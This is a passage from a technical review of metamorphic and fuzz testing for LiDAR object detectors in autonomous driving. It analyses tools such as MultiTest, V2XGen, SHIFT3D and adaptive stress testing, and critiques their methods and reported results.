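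Simulated fog with 50 m visibility would leave all 757 points in place at 30% of their original strength. Uniform fog would hide a surface at 10 m that the sensor can just detect at 120 m in clear air only if visibility fell to about 12 m. This doesn't refute the fog model, because a jet of mist isn't natural fog, but a tester who wants to cover spray from a lorry or steam from a drain needs a model of small, dense clouds.

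Even in the mist, the car had about as many points as it would have at 16 m in clear air, so a detector should still find it. Zheng and colleagues trained a generative network on the recordings and used it to add artificial mist to cars in KITTI and nuScenes scans. They counted a success whenever the detector missed a car it had found without the mist. On KITTI, the success rate was 87% against TED and 93% against PointPillars.

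These rates are far higher than one would expect from missing points alone. When Pham and colleagues removed 60% of the points on each object, the number of objects detected changed by 9.8% for TED and 20.8% for PointPillars. The artificial mist also adds points, and Zheng and colleagues could adjust its density. TED's losses rose from 73% to 87% as they relaxed one limit on how many mist points the simulated sensor records. They also attached the mist directly to the car's sides, whereas the recorded mist was 2 to 8 m away.

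The largest gap between the generator's mist points and recorded ones was 0.38, compared with 5.81 for an existing rain simulator, which is a weak baseline because it was built for rain. This comparison covers the shape of the mist but not how many points remain on the car behind it.

The recordings would make a better test, because the same parked car with and without mist is a real source and follow-up pair that needs no simulator. Running the detectors on those frames would show how often real mist makes them miss a car that still has about 300 points.

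## Inserting, moving and removing objects

A tester who wants a busier junction, or the same junction without a parked van, has to add or remove objects in the recorded scan. An added car needs the right number of points for its distance, with points only on the sides that face the sensor, and it has to hide whatever is behind it. If the edited scan breaks these rules, the detector may miss an object only because the scan is physically impossible.

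### Finding a place on the road

Gao and colleagues built MultiTest for systems that combine LiDAR with a camera, but it can also test a LiDAR detector alone. To choose a position (x, y, z) and heading for each car it inserts, the tool first runs CENet, a neural network that assigns every point in the scan to a class such as road or building. It then joins the road points into a surface of small triangles and samples the position and heading from that surface.

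TauLiM, an insertion tool that Lin, Liu and colleagues published in 2022, fits a flat plane to the ground instead. A common way to do this is to fit planes through many small random sets of points and keep the plane with the most other points close to it. Gao and colleagues object that such a plane also includes pavements and central reservations. A kerb is only 10 to 15 cm high, so a tolerance that allows for an uneven road easily includes it. A flat plane also can't follow a change in slope. If the road begins to climb at 2% ten metres ahead, a car placed on the plane at 50 m sits 80 cm too low.

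The new car must not overlap anything already in the scene. MultiTest computes the smallest box around the car and rejects the position if other objects' points fall inside it. This check can miss overlaps, because a parked car has hardly any points on its far side, and a new car could overlap that side without its box containing any of them. Guo and colleagues' tool V2XGen, which edits scans from several cars at once, instead compares the new car's box with the labelled boxes of existing objects. This catches overlaps on the far side too, but only for labelled objects.

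MultiTest takes its cars from ShapeNet, a public library of 3D models. Gao and colleagues started with 3,483 car models and kept 1,674 after discarding damaged files and vehicles rarely seen on roads, such as racing cars. They inserted no pedestrians or cyclists.

### Casting the rays

Ray casting computes where each laser beam would hit the model. The program follows each beam from the sensor, at vertical angle φ and horizontal angle θ, and finds the smallest distance r at which the beam meets one of the model's triangles. It adds a point there, or no point if the beam misses the model. Because each beam stops at its first hit, the program needs no separate rule to keep the far side of the car empty.

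Suppose the rear of a car is a flat rectangle 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high, standing on a road 1.73 m below the sensor and 20 m straight ahead of it. A beam hits it if θ is within 2.58 degrees of straight ahead and φ is between 0.66 and 4.94 degrees below the horizontal. The table uses the horizontal step of 0.18 degrees derived earlier for KITTI's sensor and the 0.4 degrees from Velodyne's data sheet.

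| Distance | Horizontal steps | Beams | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 57 | 21 | about 1,210 |
| 20 m | 28.6 | 10.7 | about 310 |
| 40 m | 14.3 | 5.4 | about 77 |

With a horizontal step of 0.17 degrees, the car would have about 325 points at 20 m and 81 at 40 m. According to its documentation, monoDrive's simulated LiDAR, modelled on Velodyne's 16- and 32-beam units, lets users choose any step from 0.1 to 0.4 degrees. At 0.4 degrees, with the same vertical spacing, the car would have about 140 points at 20 m. The tester therefore has to use the settings of the sensor that recorded the seed.

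A car copied from 20 m and pasted unchanged at 40 m would have four times as many points as a real car at that distance. Its rows of points would be 0.2 degrees apart, half the 0.4-degree spacing of the sensor's beams.

In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) examined Apollo 5.0, PointPillars and PointRCNN and found that all three generally ignore how objects hide one another and how points thin out with distance. A detector could therefore detect a car at 40 m whose points are impossibly dense for that distance, and still miss a real car there.

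### What the new car hides

A beam that hits the new car can't also hit the wall behind it. With one echo per beam, the range after the insertion is the smaller of two distances:

r_after = min(r_recorded, r_new car)

Inserting a car into a scan replaces the recorded point in each laser direction where the car is nearer. Where a recorded object is nearer, its point stays, so a lamp post in front of the car leaves a vertical gap in it. If a direction has no recorded point, the car's point is added. The total number of points therefore changes little, and a scan that gains 300 points without losing any is suspect.

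Applying the formula directly requires assigning each recorded point to a beam. Soutullo et al. showed that the manufacturer's corrections make this assignment inexact. Gao et al. and Guo et al. instead find the region hidden behind the new car and delete the background points there. Guo et al. also describe deleting the parts of the new car that lie behind existing objects.

The example car hides all the road behind it within the sensor's 120 m range. Its roof is only 23 cm lower than the sensor, so if the roof's far edge is 24 m away, a beam that just clears it reaches level road at 24 × 1.73 / 0.23, or about 180 m. If a pedestrian 1.75 m tall stands 30 m away in the same direction, only the top 31 cm is visible, which is about four points. The pedestrian is about 82% hidden, so a tester who applied MultiTest's 90% limit to pedestrians would still expect a box.

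### What ray casting leaves out

A ray-cast car has less noise and fewer missing points than a car in a real scan. MultiTest therefore removes a small random share of its points, to imitate pulses too weak for the receiver to detect, and adds Gaussian noise to the rest. In a real scan, however, the missing points are concentrated on windows, which let most of the light through, and on dark or slanting paint.

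*Towards Zero Domain Gap* (Manivasagam, 2023) compares simulated scans with recorded ones and corrects the simulated scans by dropping points, adding further echoes from a single pulse, adding spurious points, and adjusting points where the simulated material or shape is wrong. MultiTest's random removal and noise cover only some of these corrections.

Gao and colleagues explain how to compute the coordinates of each new point but give no rule for its reflected intensity, which many detectors use. In *Point Cloud Recombination*, Padusinski, Steinhauser and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by scanning physical targets and placing the recorded points in real scenes, so that intensity and material effects are genuine. However, someone has to build and scan each target.

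A simple way to check how much these shortcomings matter is to replace a recorded car that the detector finds reliably with a simulated car of the same size in the same place. If the detector misses the simulated car much more often than the original, the simulation is a likely cause of failures in the other tests too. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues report running this control.

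### How realistic MultiTest's scans are

Gao and colleagues measured realism with the Fréchet range distance (FRD). They passed real and edited scans through RangeNet++, a network that labels points, and compared the features it computes internally. With μ for the mean and Σ for the covariance of these features, r for real scans and g for generated ones:

FRD = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

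Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Two sets of scans with the same mean and covariance have an FRD of 0. Gao and colleagues edited 200 KITTI frames with each of five methods:

| Source of the car's points | Position | FRD |
|---|---|---|
| copied from another KITTI scan | random | 148.2 |
| copied from another KITTI scan | on the road, no collision | 115.6 |
| ray casting | random | 111.1 |
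| ray casting | on the road, no collision (MultiTest) | 88.9 |
| TauLiM | on a fitted plane | 133.6 |

Position and ray casting each lower the FRD by about a fifth to a quarter. The comparison doesn't include the FRD between two groups of unedited scans, so it shows that MultiTest is better than the alternatives but not how close its scans come to a real sensor's.

They also asked 16 people with at least a master's degree, seven of whom had more than two years' experience with autonomous driving, to rank the first four methods on 20 scenes. The participants preferred MultiTest for its images, its point clouds and the agreement between the two. People are less likely to notice a row of points between two beams than a car on the pavement.

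For systems that also use a camera, MultiTest uses Blender, a 3D graphics program, to draw the same car in the photograph and a neural network to adjust its colours. The boxes in the point cloud and the photograph then overlap with an average IoU of 0.82. When the researchers combined TauLiM with MetaOD, Wang and Su's tool for photographs, the IoU was 0.01 because each tool placed the car independently.

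### The fitness function

A car inserted on an empty stretch of road rarely confuses a detector. MultiTest therefore gives each edited scan a fitness score, which is higher when the detector makes more serious errors:

F_missed = Σ (1 − d/d_max), over all missed cars

F_false = Σ (1 − d/d_max) · c, over all false boxes

F_location = max (1 − IoU), over the remaining boxes

Fitness = 0.5 · F_missed + 0.25 · F_false + 0.25 · F_location

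Here d is the distance from the sensor, capped at the sensor's maximum d_max, and c is the detector's confidence in the false box. Nearby errors get more weight because the car has less time to react to them.

For example, with a d_max of 120 m, a detector might miss one car at 12 m and another at 60 m, report a false one at 30 m with a confidence of 0.6, and place its worst remaining box with an IoU of 0.6. Then F_missed is 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, F_false is 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 and F_location is 0.4. The fitness is 0.7 + 0.11 + 0.1, or about 0.91, and the missed cars account for more than three quarters of it.

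The search itself is simple:

1. MultiTest computes the fitness of the unchanged seed.
2. It picks a random car model and a valid position, inserts the car and runs the detector.
3. If the fitness rises, it keeps the new scan and inserts the next car there. If not, it discards the scan and tries another position, up to five times per car.
4. It stops after three cars. A seed produces no test if none of the insertions raised its fitness.

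Inserting more cars makes the search slower. In a separate trial on 50 seeds, Gao and colleagues allowed ten tries per car. With SECOND, a LiDAR-only detector, MultiTest inserted one car in 84% of the seeds, three in 54% and six in 20%. The average number of attempts rose from 1.3 to 10.9 and then to 50.2. Gao and colleagues call this growth exponential, but these three values fit quadratic growth better.

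### The faults MultiTest found

Gao and colleagues tested five systems. EPNet, FConv and CLOCs combine LiDAR and camera data, SECOND uses only LiDAR, and Cascade R-CNN uses only the camera. They started from 200 KITTI frames, repeated each experiment five times, and counted only errors where the system's confidence exceeded 0.5. The table gives averages for the four systems that return 3D boxes.

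| Insertion | Fall in AP (points) | Missed cars | False detections | Localisation errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 9.0 | 72 | 45 | 35 |
| Guided by fitness | 22.8 | 108 | 50 | 36 |

Guidance increased the number of missed cars by half and barely changed the other errors. This may be because the scoring formula gives missed cars twice the weight of other errors and adds to the score for each one, whereas F_location depends only on the worst box. As printed, the formula for F_location also compares every remaining detection with every remaining true box. Two well-detected cars that don't overlap would therefore give F_location its maximum of 1, and finding misplaced boxes could not raise it further. The program may match each detection to the right true box, but the nearly unchanged number of localisation errors would fit the printed formula.

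The false detections are less convincing evidence than the missed cars. On the same number of seeds, scans made with TauLiM produced an average of 41 false detections, nearly as many as MultiTest's 45 and 50. Most of them may have been present before anyone inserted a car, and Gao and colleagues give no count for the unchanged frames. The seeds can't have contained many missed cars, because scans made with TauLiM produced only 8.

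Part of guided insertion's advantage may come from extra computation, because it can discard an easy scan and try again. The paper compares the methods using equal numbers of seeds but doesn't state that they had equal numbers of detector runs.

The experiment also used KITTI's labels. MultiTest's relation needs only the source output and the inserted car's box, but the published algorithm loads each seed's labels and computes the fitness from them. The error counts therefore count differences from the labels and may include errors the detector had already made on the seed.

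### What retraining improved

For each system, Gao and colleagues generated 1,000 new tests, added 200 of them to the KITTI training set, retrained the system and measured AP on the other 800. The table gives the results for 3D boxes.

| System | Sensors | KITTI benchmark | Generated tests, before | After guided tests | After unguided tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | LiDAR | 89.1 | 65.8 | 76.4 | 74.9 |
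| EPNet | LiDAR and camera | 89.5 | 75.5 | 80.9 | 77.3 |
| FConv | LiDAR and camera | 90.4 | 58.0 | 82.7 | 79.3 |
| CLOCs | LiDAR and camera | 89.4 | 62.3 | 83.6 | 81.5 |

The paper's headline figure is a 24% relative gain in average AP, from 69.1 to 86.2, which combines results for 3D boxes and 2D boxes in photographs. Cascade R-CNN, which takes no LiDAR input, improved the most, from 60.2 to 94.9. SECOND gained 10.7 points, or 16%, and unguided insertions produced nearly the same gain.

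Before retraining, adding a camera to LiDAR didn't reliably make a system more robust. FConv and CLOCs, which use both sensors, scored lower on the tests generated for them than SECOND, which uses only LiDAR, scored on its tests. The scores are only roughly comparable because MultiTest searched for each system's weaknesses separately.

The 800 test scans came from the same simulator and library of cars as the 200 training scans, so a detector could score higher on them by learning what MultiTest's simulated cars look like. Gao and colleagues do not report the retrained detectors' AP on ordinary KITTI scans. Pham and colleagues found that performance on those scans dropped when they trained on thinned objects.

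### Reusing recorded objects

A tester can also take a car's points from another recorded scan, with their real intensities and gaps. Those points fit only the distance and viewing angle at which the car was recorded. Rotating the points around the sensor preserves both, so a car recorded 20 m straight ahead can be placed anywhere 20 m from the sensor, as long as its heading turns by the same angle and the road is at the same height.

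In *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems*, Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan (2022) developed a general method for such edits and tried it on street photographs. Each test is a pair, a sensor reading S and its correct interpretation I. A mutation m changes both, and the perception system P passes if:

P(m(S)) ≈ m(I)

The method starts from the labels and can add a car only if they include a road. It searches for a recorded car from a similar context. Woodlief and colleagues call a sensor reading "conforming" if a real-world scene could have produced it. A failure on a nonconforming reading is probably a false alarm.

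Christian, Woodlief and Elbaum (2023), in *Generating Realistic and Diverse Tests for LiDAR-Based Perception Systems*, extended this work to LiDAR. They changed real scans while preserving "realism invariants", properties that keep an edited scan realistic. One example would be an empty shadow behind every solid object. They aimed to produce scenes that are rare in existing datasets, and oracles that identify errors that could endanger people. They generated more than 50,000 tests for five perception systems and found errors that could have had real consequences on the road.

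Guo and colleagues describe the task of these five systems as semantic segmentation, which assigns each point to a class such as car or road instead of drawing boxes around objects. Such a system can label half of a car's points correctly and the rest as vegetation, an error with no direct equivalent among missed or misplaced boxes. The study is good evidence that edited real scans expose faults in LiDAR software, but its results can't be combined with those for detectors.

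Christian and colleagues describe their false positive rate as low, but at this scale even a 1% rate would leave someone with 500 false alarms to sort out from 50,000 tests. Other researchers can check the result because the *Artifact* (2023) entry for the study lists the tool and a version of each tested system as publicly available.

*MetaLiDAR* (2024) tests detectors using three metamorphic relations for individual objects, with a separate module to make the follow-up scans for each. It then automatically checks the detector's outputs on the original and follow-up scans. Across five LiDAR detectors the tool found 181,547 inconsistencies, and retraining on its scans made the detectors more robust. The total grows with the number of scans, and one weakness can cause thousands of inconsistencies, so it is not a count of separate faults.

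### Removing an object

When a label gives an object's box, deleting the points inside takes one line of code. Filling the empty area behind it is harder. V2XGen by Guo and colleagues does this in three steps:

1. It joins the recorded road points into a surface that continues through the gap.
2. It casts the sensor's rays onto this surface.
3. It looks for labelled objects that lay partly in the shadow, inserts a model of the same size at each one's position, and casts rays onto that too.

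On a level road, beams pointing 5.0, 4.6 and 4.2 degrees below the horizontal hit the ground 19.8, 21.5 and 23.6 m from a sensor mounted 1.73 m high. The new points must form arcs at these distances and join the recorded arcs on either side, because a visible break would reveal the edit.

When the tool removes a van, it can't recover a child who was hidden behind it. The test is still valid because the filled scan represents a different but complete scene with no child in it, so a detector should not find one.

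These three steps don't restore walls or trees, because those have no labelled boxes. Beams that should reach a house wall behind the van therefore return nothing. The third step may also fill in the missing half of a half-hidden hatchback from a different model, and if the detector then misses the car, the mismatched halves may be the cause.

V2XGen moves, turns or resizes an object by replacing it, and Guo and colleagues keep these changes small. They turn a car by 5 to 30 degrees, so that it still faces roughly the same way, and scale each side by a factor between 0.9 and 1.1. After moving a car, the tool recalculates its vertical position so that it stands on the road.

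### Several cars sharing scans

V2XGen tests cooperative perception, in which cars send one another their scans or what they have computed from them. A car may then learn about a pedestrian whom it can't see but an oncoming car can. The input s is a set of scans, one from each car, and the system CP returns a single set of boxes. In this notation, the insertion and deletion relations become:

Insertion: CP(σ(s, e)) ≈ CP(s) ∪ GT_e

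Deletion: CP(τ(s, e)) ≈ CP(s) \ GT_e

σ inserts the object e into every scan, τ removes it from them, and GT_e is its ground-truth bounding box. Each scan needs its own ray casting because one car's LiDAR may hit the front of the object while another's hits the rear. V2XGen converts the chosen position into each car's coordinates and accepts it only if it lies on the road in all the scans.

The recordings came from V2V4Real, a dataset of real drives in which cars carried 32-beam Velodyne sensors. According to Guo and colleagues, the dataset's developer confirmed a positioning error in the vehicle data. This makes inserted cars slightly unrealistic, because V2XGen places them using the recorded positions. Their points from two scans line up exactly, while a real car's may be offset.

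V2XGen's FRD was 5.2% lower than that of simpler editing tools after one edit, 8.6% lower after two and 12.5% lower after three. It still rose from 184 after one edit to 218 after three, so the scans became less like recorded ones as edits were added.

Its fitness function rewards errors that cooperation should have prevented. For hidden objects, each missed one contributes:

(share hidden from the main car) × (share visible to each partner, multiplied together)

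An object 80% hidden from the main car and 10% hidden from its only partner contributes 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 to the score. If the object is also 80% hidden from the partner, the contribution falls to 0.16, because the partner could hardly have helped. A second score works the same way for objects far from the main car and near a partner.

Guo and colleagues tested six systems and kept the 15% of edited scenes with the highest fitness. The system that shares raw scans made 2,067 errors on hidden objects in these scenes, compared with 719 in a random 15%. Its error rate rose much less, from 28% to 39%, so most of the increase in errors seems to come from choosing scenes with more hidden objects, and a smaller part from choosing objects that are harder to detect.

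After retraining on the generated scenes, the six systems made 54.9% fewer errors on hidden objects and 30.2% fewer on distant ones in a new set of edited scenes. Guo and colleagues also measured AP on the original recordings, which the MultiTest study did not do, and found an average rise of 6.4%. However, they made the retraining scenes from half of the test recordings, and the other half came from the same nine drives. The retrained systems may have learned those particular streets, so a fairer test would use drives that supplied none of the seeds.

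## Searching for failures: random, coverage-guided and fitness-guided

Even with realistic mutation operators, a tester can't try every possible scan. MultiTest's library has 1,674 car models. With 2,000 possible positions and 36 headings, inserting a single car into a single frame gives about 120 million different scans, and a detector that runs at 62 frames a second would need more than three weeks to process them. A fuzzer therefore has to choose which scans to try, either at random or by using a score to decide which earlier scans to change further.

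### The fuzzing loop

Most fuzzers that use a score follow roughly the same steps:

1. Take a scan x from the queue, which at first holds only recorded seeds.
2. Pick a mutation operator and a strength within its permitted range.
3. Make the changed scan x′ and work out the expected boxes from the metamorphic relation.
4. Check that x′ is valid. If an inserted car overlaps another one, for example, discard x′ and return to step 2.
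5. Run the detector on x′ and record any violation.
6. Compute the score of x′.
7. If the score is higher than that of x, add x′ to the queue. Otherwise discard x′.
8. Return x to the queue and repeat until the budget runs out.

Changes can accumulate because the queue eventually contains scans that have already been changed. Five rounds of 2 cm noise can move a point by 10 cm, well outside the sensor's specification, even though each round is within it. The validity check in step 4 should therefore compare x′ with the original recording as well as with x.

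Tools differ in which inputs they keep. SimsV, the fuzzer in *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, replaces a scene with its changed version when the score improves, so its queue always holds ten scenes. *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) keeps an input if it raises the score or causes a violation.

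The choice in step 1 also matters. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) measured what share of seeds ever led to a failure when fuzzing four image classifiers. The method from *TensorFuzz* (2018), an early fuzzer for neural networks, draws from a pool of six inputs, five of which are the newest in the queue. Only 7% of its seeds led to a failure. A method that makes an input less likely to be chosen each time it is used reached 65%, and limiting each seed to about 100 changes raised this to 78%. A LiDAR fuzzer that keeps returning to the same few frames would similarly waste most of its recordings.

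### Random search

A random fuzzer skips steps 6 and 7 and changes the recorded seeds directly. It needs no access to the detector's internals, and only its operators and seeds bias it towards particular kinds of failure. If a share p of the changed scans violates the relation, the fuzzer finds its first violation after 1/p runs on average. At Zhou and Sun's rate of 2.7%, that is about 37 runs.

Random search spends most of its time on scans that the detector handles easily, but this may not matter if runs are fast. If the detector processes 62 frames a second, random search needs about 27 minutes to find a failure that occurs once in 100,000 scans, excluding the time to make the scans. Simulated drives are much slower. SimsV took eight hours to run 300 five-second drives, partly because its developers slowed the simulator down to record neuron activity. At that rate, 100,000 drives would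 take 111 days, so guidance is far more useful there.

### Neuron coverage

Fuzzers for conventional programs often keep an input if it executes code that no earlier input reached. This doesn't work for a neural network, because nearly every input executes the same code. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage as a substitute. A neuron counts as active if its output exceeds a threshold t, and the coverage of a test set T is the share of the network's neurons N that at least one test activates:

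NC(T) = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for some x in T}| / |N|

*CAGFuzz* (2019) describes the measure this way in words, although its printed formula requires every test to activate the neuron.

Suppose a network has three neurons and t is 0.5. The fuzzer starts with scan A and tries two changes to it:

| Scan | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Coverage so far | Detector's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
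| A, the seed | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1/3 | correct |
| B, A with a parked car moved | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1/3 | misses a pedestrian |
| C, A with a van added | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 2/3 | correct |

The fuzzer keeps C because it activates neuron 2 for the first time, and discards B. It records B's violation but doesn't explore scans similar to B, even though the detector failed on it.

Other versions of coverage are more detailed. k-multisection coverage divides each neuron's output range on the training data into k sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Surprise coverage is based on how far the neuron activations an input produces are from those produced by the training data.

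### Does higher coverage find more faults?

*DeepXplore* argued for neuron coverage partly because it varies between networks and test sets. Together, the 10,000 MNIST test images of handwritten digits activated 58%, 76% and 84% of the neurons in three networks, so new tests could still raise coverage. Another test set had already reached 100%, so a fuzzer could not raise coverage any further.

Most later studies that looked for a link between coverage and faults found little. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found a weak negative correlation (−0.16 to −0.29) between neuron coverage and one robustness score. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) found no moderate or strong positive correlation between any of five coverage measures and the share of adversarial inputs (inputs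 altered to fool the network) in a test set. A sixth measure, tested on 200 sets of 1,000 images, had a correlation of −0.54. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) reports that significant positive correlations between coverage and faults were rare.

*Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) measures coverage of only the "critical pathways" through a network and finds that tests covering more of them fail more often, on both MNIST and the CIFAR image dataset. Counting selected neurons may therefore work better than counting all of them.

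A fuzzer uses coverage to choose its next input, and a correlation between test sets doesn't show whether this helps. Vekariya and colleagues examined this use of coverage, but all 84 of their configurations used some coverage measure, so their results can't show whether any of them beats random choice. The resulting tests differed only modestly in value, but running times differed greatly. The fastest measure, which uses the distance between an input's internal representation and the average for its class, took about two hours on average. Neuron coverage took nearly nine times as long, and k-multisection coverage took more than two days.

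All of these studies used image classifiers. Evidence from 3D networks is scarce, and the best comes from SimsV, which tested Apollo 7.0 in a simulator. Over 300 scenes, the neuron coverage of Apollo's LiDAR network rose only from 81% to 83%. SimsV placed most obstacles on the left when it used neuron coverage as its score, but all around the car when it used the number of undetected obstacles. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* concludes that raising neuron coverage does not increase the number of undetected obstacles. The maps of obstacle positions show that the two scores lead to different scenes, but a count of undetected obstacles under each score would be better evidence for this conclusion. The study also did not compare SimsV with random search.

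SimsV counts a neuron as active if its mean output exceeds 0.1, which may explain some of the poor result. In a convolutional network, that mean usually covers the whole bird's-eye grid. On a grid like that of Apollo's older network, a pedestrian occupies about nine of 262,144 cells, so adding or removing a pedestrian hardly changes the mean. A coverage measure for LiDAR might work better if it used only the cells around each object.

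SimsV also compares each new scene only with the one it came from. In the three-neuron example, a change to C that reactivates neuron 1 would count as progress, even though A had already activated it. The fuzzer could alternate between two kinds of scene without increasing total coverage. LiRTest's finding that its scans activated different neurons is weak evidence that they can reveal faults, until someone shows that coverage beats random choice on a 3D detector.

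### Fitness from the detector's own output

A more direct approach is to score a scan by how close the detector is to failing. Suppose the confidence cut-off is 0.5 and the detector gives a pedestrian a confidence of 0.92. One change lowers it to 0.80, a second to 0.66 and a third to 0.45, and the pedestrian's box disappears. A fuzzer that only counts missed pedestrians gives the first two changes the same score as a useless one, while a fuzzer that uses confidence keeps each change and builds on it. MultiTest's fitness function uses the errors, so it has less information to guide the search before the first error.

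The easiest way to lower the detector's confidence in a pedestrian is to hide the pedestrian or delete their points. The search will do this unless the validity check rules it out, for example by requiring a minimum number of points on the object. It may also return hundreds of nearly identical failing scans of the same pedestrian, so the tester should limit the number of tests per object.

Chen, Chen and colleagues, in *SHIFT3D* (2023), used such a score to find car shapes that are hard to detect. The tool inserts a car into a Waymo scan and computes a loss from every box y that the detector proposes:

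L = −Σ IoU(y*, y) · log(1 − p)

Here y* is the inserted car's true box and p is the detector's confidence in y. A proposal with an IoU of 0.8 adds 1.84 to the loss at a confidence of 0.9, but only 0.41 at a confidence of 0.4. SHIFT3D can access the detector's weights, so it can calculate which small change to the car's shape reduces the loss fastest. It repeats this for 40 steps, with a penalty for moving too far from the original shape. It can change the car's position and orientation (its pose) instead.

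Chen and colleagues tested PointPillars on five kinds of car in 500 scenes. They inserted each car 15 to 50 m away and required at least 300 points on it. For comparison, they also changed each shape by the same amount in a random direction. They measured the area under the curve of recall against the confidence cut-off, which equals the average confidence in the inserted car if a car without a box counts as zero.

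| Car | Unchanged | Random shape | Guided shape | Random pose | Guided pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupe | 0.755 | 0.716 | 0.466 | 0.683 | 0.580 |
| Sports car | 0.756 | 0.721 | 0.448 | 0.705 | 0.574 |
| SUV | 0.755 | 0.728 | 0.469 | 0.719 | 0.571 |
| Convertible | 0.681 | 0.625 | 0.390 | 0.611 | 0.489 |
| Beach wagon | 0.779 | 0.746 | 0.514 | 0.713 | 0.648 |

Random changes to the shape lowered average confidence by 0.03 to 0.06, and SHIFT3D's guided changes lowered it by 0.27 to 0.31. The comparison favours guidance, because SHIFT3D keeps the best of up to 40 shapes while the random method tries only one. A fairer baseline would draw 40 random shapes and keep the one with the lowest confidence. The true effect may also be larger than reported, because any box centred within 5 m of the inserted car counts as detecting it, so a box on a neighbouring car can hide a failure.

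The hard shapes share features, which makes them useful for diagnosis. Many have a lower chassis, and the detector's confidence in one sports car with a lower chassis and a squarer front fell from 0.91 to 0.04. Training on 2,000 scenes with such cars raised average confidence in new hard shapes from 0.482 to 0.514. It also raised confidence in the unchanged cars by 0.023, so most of the small gain may have little to do with shape.

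Tu, Ren and colleagues found an even larger gap between random and optimised changes in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (2020). They put objects on the roofs of cars in KITTI scans. A random object barely lowered detection, but an optimised one hid the car in about 80% of cases for variants of the PIXOR detector, 57.5% for PointPillars and 32.3% for PointRCNN. A car counts as hidden if no box reaches an IoU of 0.7 with it, so some of these cars probably still had a box that was slightly too inaccurate to count.

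Tu and colleagues also tried ordinary roof loads such as a canoe, a bicycle and a couch. Before any optimisation, these hid the car from the detector in 14% to 27% of cases. This result matters more for everyday traffic than the 80%, because people carry such loads on their cars.

Random objects were far more useful for training than for finding failures. After Tu and colleagues retrained PIXOR with random roof loads, a new search against it succeeded in 14% of cases, down from 77%. AP on ordinary KITTI scans stayed about the same.

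### Searching for likely failures in rain

A search that only looks for low confidence may find a scan that would almost never occur. Adaptive stress testing also accounts for the probability of the change. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) brought the method from aircraft collision avoidance to driving. *How Do We Fail?* (Delecki, Itkina and colleagues, 2022) then applied it to LiDAR perception in simulated rain.

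The system under test consists of PointPillars, a tracker and a path predictor. At each step of a recorded drive, the search chooses a random disturbance a, with known probability p(a), from a rain model that removes or displaces points. Each step before a failure adds log p(a) to the score, and a large penalty applies if the drive ends without a failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most probable sequence of disturbances that causes a failure has the highest score. A tree search tries up to 2,000 sequences per drive, focusing on those with promising beginnings.

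Tracking fails when the tracker loses a vehicle or estimates its position more than 2 m off. Prediction fails when all of the predictor's five best guesses end more than 15 m from where the vehicle goes. Delecki and colleagues ignore failures that also occur without rain, which makes the dry drive a source test, but they use human labels to measure the errors.

The table gives the share of 123 nuScenes drives in which each method found at least one failure.

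| Test | Random search | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain, 20 to 40 mm an hour | 25.1% | 51.2% |
| Lighter rain, 5 to 15 mm an hour | 22.1% | 31.7% |
| Lighter rain, prediction failures only | 21.9% | 29.3% |

Both methods had the same number of tries, although guided search took 90 minutes per drive and random search took 60. In heavy rain, guided search found failures in about 63 drives and random search in 31, so at least 32 drives had failures that random search missed. If each random try was an independent run through the drive, 2,000 tries without a failure mean that the chance of finding one is probably below 0.15% per try. Guided search can evidently find failures that rare.

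Every failure in the first two tests was in tracking, so these tests show what brief detection errors can lead to, but not how often PointPillars misses a car in a single frame. In a separate example, removing 15 points from a turning car in one frame reversed its detected heading, and its predicted path then went the opposite way. A competing method that removes the most important points in every frame needed to remove 112 points and prevented the car from being detected at all.

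"Most likely" here describes a single pattern of missing points. In that example, the model removes each point on the car with a probability of 0.1, so each additional missing point makes a pattern one-ninth as likely. The search is therefore biased toward patterns with few missing points. But if the car has 100 points, the most likely pattern, with no points missing, occurs only once in about 38,000 frames. Exactly ten points are missing in 13% of frames, because there are trillions of ways to choose them. The most likely single failure may thus be very different from the failures a car would meet most often.

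### Braking for a block of points

To count failures, a tester must first know which reactions are wrong. *FuzzSense* (Roberts, Teply and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this becomes unclear. The tool adds a block of LiDAR points to every frame of a simulated drive with the Autoware driving software and compares the result with a "golden run" without the block. It steps through a grid of block positions and sizes, without using a score to guide the search.

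The car's behaviour did not become unsafe when the block was about 30 m ahead and outside the lane. The car slowed down when the block was on its path, and it stopped and could not continue when the block was close in front. Roberts and colleagues consider this a vulnerability because the software failed to filter out the added points. They describe the experiment as an initial test case and make no claim about how often such failures occur.

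Braking is the right reaction if the points look like a wall, because the scan contains no sign that someone added them, and a car that ignored solid-looking obstacles would be far more dangerous. The result doesn't show that Autoware misread the scan, though it may still matter for security, since an attacker might be able to create false points.

The test itself may also be why the car can't continue. The block stays at a fixed distance from the sensor during a drive, so it apparently moves with the car. When the car stops, the block stops too and remains in the way.

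Two tests with the same block would give a clearer answer. In the first, the tester deletes every recorded point behind the block, since a solid wall would hide them. The insertion relation then applies, and the detector should report an obstacle. In the second, the tester keeps those points and thins the block until it matches recorded exhaust or spray. The laser now passes through the cloud, so the original boxes should stay the same and no new one should appear. A detector that reports an obstacle in both tests does not distinguish vapour from a wall. This weakness is plausible because Sun and colleagues found that detectors generally ignore how objects hide one another.

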